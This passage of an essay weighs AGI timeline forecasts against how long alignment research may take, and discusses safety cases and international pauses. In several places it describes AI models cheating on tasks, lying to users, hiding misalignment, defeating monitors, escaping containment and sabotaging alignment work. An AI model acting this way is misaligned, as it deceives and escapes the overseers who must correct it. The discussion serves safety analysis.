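The panel's AGI is a different milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave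 2047.

The survey has no earlier answers to the AGI question to compare with. But panellists who had already forecast AI's impact by 2040 now expected a somewhat larger impact than they had nine months earlier, and they may still be expecting too little. The experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours. This is only one benchmark, but most of the growth they expected by the end of the year happened in less than a month.

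The forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, falls between the two. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post reported that the site's median date for AGI, as of 4 September, was February 2033. If that figure comes from the site's long-running question about general AI, the system must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test and direct a robot to assemble a model car. Slow progress in robotics could then make the Metaculus date later without affecting the panel's, because the panel's definition excludes physical work.

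METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is about yet another event, when AI has automated nearly all AI research and development. Throughout the table, the alignment work is ready in 2036.

| Milestone | Whose forecast | Median date | The work is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | mid-2028 | about 8 years late |
| Automated coder | Lifland, April 2026 | mid-2030 | about 6 years late |
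| 99% of AI R&D automated | METR, February 2026 | about 2032 | about 4 years late |
| General AI | Metaculus, September 2026 | February 2033 | about 3 years late |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | 14 years early |

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours looked at forecasts from five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. It also concluded that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

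### Pace or event?

Kokotajlo's date and the panel's are about 22 years apart. Differing definitions seem to explain very little of the gap, even though an automated coder only has to write software and the panel's AGI also has to outperform accountants and lawyers.

Kokotajlo's group also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard requires more ability than the panel's. Yet Kokotajlo's August median for it was November 2028, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post. That is only about a year after the October 2027 date for an automated coder, a much easier milestone.

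Most of the other two decades must come from different expectations about how fast AI will improve. The panel also requires a product on sale at a reasonable price, and its members may expect regulation that Kokotajlo's forecast leaves out. Those differences might add several years, but they seem unlikely to add twenty.

The choice of milestone therefore hardly affects whether alignment seems on track to someone who expects progress as fast as Kokotajlo does. It matters much more to someone who expects slow progress, because decades could pass between the first automated coder and an AI that outperforms professionals in every office job.

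Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the same event, so their two-year difference in April was purely about pace. Under the AI Futures Project's April update, Lifland guessed that the largest part was "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. They also disagreed about how quickly AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Lifland considered that speed by far the most important number for how fast AI progresses after the automated coder.

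METR found a similar sensitivity in the project's earlier model, which has 33 parameters. One of them controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Nobody has measured this parameter well, yet it can account for nearly the whole gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and the panel's.

The AI Futures Project called this a huge weakness and added methods based on uplift and on company revenue. All three methods gave quite similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the project admits that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts weren't converging, even though Kokotajlo's median was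 less than two and a half years away. The project members who replied found this worrying too.

For a first critical try, the milestone that matters is the arrival of a system able to take over, and none of these milestones marks that exactly. Such a system might never be sold, might cost fifty times as much as a human worker and might be poor at half the professions on the panel's list. It could exist in one company's data centre long before the panel agreed that AGI had arrived. An automated coder might be unable to take over, but it could speed up the development of a system that can. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would need a different milestone, perhaps the point at which governments stop depending on taxes from wages.

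### What a median leaves out

"Eight years late" also sounds more certain than the forecasts are. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, thought the AI Futures Project's model was too confident. The project lists his own estimates as a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. On those numbers, alignment research finished in 2036 would still have a little under a 20% chance of being ready before an automated coder.

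Under the panel's forecast, research described as fourteen years early could still be too late. The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying these gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and perhaps 15% by 2036. The same calculation gives only a 40% chance by 2050, so 2050 isn't the panel's even-odds date. These figures are rough because they combine the median answers to two questions.

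Whether a 15% chance of being late counts as on track depends on the consequences of being late, so two people could accept every date in the table and still reach opposite verdicts. A 15% chance would be excellent for a new airport, but many people would find it intolerable if being late meant extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and other MIRI researchers consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that regulators of nuclear power act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

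### How much work is left?

The 2036 date in the example is the weakest of the three inputs because nobody has a good way to calculate it. Researchers would have to list the remaining problems, say what would count as solving each one, and measure how fast they were solving them.

If alignment researchers had done 40% of the work by 2026 and were adding six percentage points a year, they would finish in 2036. If AI tools tripled their speed from 2028, they would finish in late 2030. But if their list left out a third of the problems, the total work would be 50% larger, and at the original speed they would finish in about 2044. Both changes are well within the range of informed opinion, and together with the uncertain date of the milestone, they could reverse almost any verdict on whether alignment is on track.

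Most of the available evidence is about how today's models behave. One example is the higher risk rating that Anthropic gave its models in August. Such risk depends on what models can do as well as on how reliably they behave, so it could rise even in a year when alignment research went well, because capabilities grew faster. The rating is useful for deciding how to run current models, but it is a poor measure of how much alignment work remains.

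The sharp drop in attacks when OpenAI ran its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software is also hard to interpret. It shows that developers can change behaviour a lot with fairly ordinary means, but also that a test in one setting can be a very poor guide to behaviour in another.

Scher and colleagues cite failures on easier problems as evidence. Users can still get around the restrictions on leading models without much difficulty, and models exploit flaws in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues argue that if developers can't prevent these failures, they are unlikely to solve the harder problems that appear only in systems whose failures people couldn't recover from.

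When a failure persists, that is better evidence that it is hard to fix if companies have a strong reason to fix it. A company can sell a model that users sometimes trick, so that problem might remain partly because nobody has to solve it. But companies have a strong commercial reason to stop a coding model from cheating on its tasks, because customers notice when the program doesn't work. The persistence of cheating therefore suggests that it is hard to prevent. It doesn't show how hard, or whether solving this problem would help with a model that cheats only when it can't be caught.

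Halstead finds it plausible that problems with alignment and sound reasoning will delay the automated coder. An AI company that had to check every program for cheating couldn't dismiss its engineers, however skilled the AI was. The milestone would then depend on part of the alignment work, so the two dates would move together. Halstead notes that the uplift figures should already reflect this problem to some extent, but that progress might slow once alignment becomes the main obstacle.

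That may not be good news, because the alignment a company needs to replace its programmers may well differ from the alignment needed for a system able to take over. A model that behaves honestly whenever someone checks its work would satisfy the company. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of Bob the dictator is about this kind of good behaviour.

### Rival verdicts

Scher and colleagues write that developers are "not on track to solve the alignment problem" before superintelligence, though they say they won't fully defend the claim. Their main reason is that nobody can adjust a trained model by hand to give it a particular goal. They want an international halt until the problem is solved, potentially for decades. The halt would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times that many.

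Kokotajlo agrees about the present course but is more hopeful that alignment can be solved. In an interview recorded in late July and published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that people could probably solve alignment with enough time, but that he didn't expect them to have enough. He thought loss of control was more likely than not if companies kept racing.

He gave several reasons why researchers couldn't just fix each failure as it appeared, as OpenAI was doing after the Hugging Face attack. A capable model that ends up misaligned may hide it until it no longer has to, so researchers don't get quick and reliable feedback. They will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training with a different design. Safe systems may also take longer to build, much as a safe car costs more than one without seat belts. He thought it was absurd to expect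 all this to be done in three months and that it would probably take more than a year.

He thought even a decade might not be enough if only humans did the research. But if people used the decade to build honest AI researchers of roughly human ability, and then ran vast numbers of them at a hundred times human speed, he thought the AIs could plausibly finish the research within a few years. This is close to the plan of OpenAI's disbanded Superalignment team, but with much more time for building the AI researchers.

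Kokotajlo and the MIRI researchers disagree most about that step. The MIRI proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would stop AI development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, would pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are roughly as capable as top human experts, and have those AIs work on alignment. If they can be trusted, MIRI's halt would give up the fastest source of help with alignment. Otherwise, Plan A would assign alignment research to systems that might sabotage it.

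Plan A also shows how policy can change whether alignment is on track, even if the research stays the same. In the hypothetical case, work that is ready in 2036 would be four years early if policy delayed the deadline to 2040. Axios reported that Plan A rests on the view that people can't prevent superintelligence altogether, only slow it down until the world is ready.

The more optimistic researchers mostly argue that the problem is tractable, which doesn't show that work on it is on schedule. Turner, for example, gave no date for a solution. If Barak is right that the problem gets only slightly harder with each generation of AI, researchers don't need to finish early as long as they keep up. Amodei came closer to giving a date with his bet on interpretability by 2030 to 2035. That would be later than Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder, close to the Metaculus date for AGI and well before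 the panel's. Interpretability is also only one of the tools that researchers may need.

Barak's argument seems the best of these, because it doesn't depend on a forecast and people can check it as they go. The incidents of 2026 give it some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic discovered real failures and changed their methods while they still could. But OpenAI had let its tests continue after earlier warnings. To keep up, developers must notice and act on problems faster than new ones appear, and the incidents of one summer aren't enough evidence to tell whether they will.

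### Judging each step instead

A developer could do without most of these forecasts by asking, before each training run or release, whether the system is safe enough. The usual way to answer is with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

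*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development as well as deployment, so a developer might have to make one before training or fine-tuning a model, or before using it internally. The Hugging Face attack came out of an internal test, so a check at release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

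Safety cases let developers justify many steps with only partial progress on alignment. A developer can argue that a weak model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and that monitoring and containment would stop a stronger one in time. Neither argument requires a complete solution to alignment or knowledge of whether AGI is coming in 2028 or 2050.

At some step, though, the model may be able to defeat its monitors and escape its containment. The only remaining argument for safety is then that the model wouldn't try to, and establishing that is the original alignment problem. If tests on weaker systems can't establish it, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, the developer has no good safety case. Alignment again faces a sharp deadline at that step, though the developer may at least recognise the step because the easier safety arguments no longer work.

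Small risks also add up over many steps. If a regulator accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe at each of twenty steps, the combined risk would be about 18%. To keep the total below 1%, the risk per step could be no more than about 0.05%, and nobody can measure the danger from an AI model that precisely. In practice, most of the risk would probably lie in a few steps, so it would be sensible to demand far stronger evidence for a large jump in ability than for a routine update.

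The main advantage of this approach is that a developer without a convincing case can wait. If alignment takes until 2036, the developer delays the dangerous training run until then or later, so there is no fixed deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies with similar provisions. They require tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development if the safeguards aren't good enough. But companies may drop such conditions under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

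Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that didn't bind anyone else might gain a couple of years. If an American company needed three more years to make its safety case, the US-only pause would cover the first sixth of that time, and then the company would face a deadline set by its competitors. The agreement would cover about two-thirds of the time.

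A rule that bound every developer would remove this deadline, and both groups propose one. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Plan A has a target of 2040 but would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.
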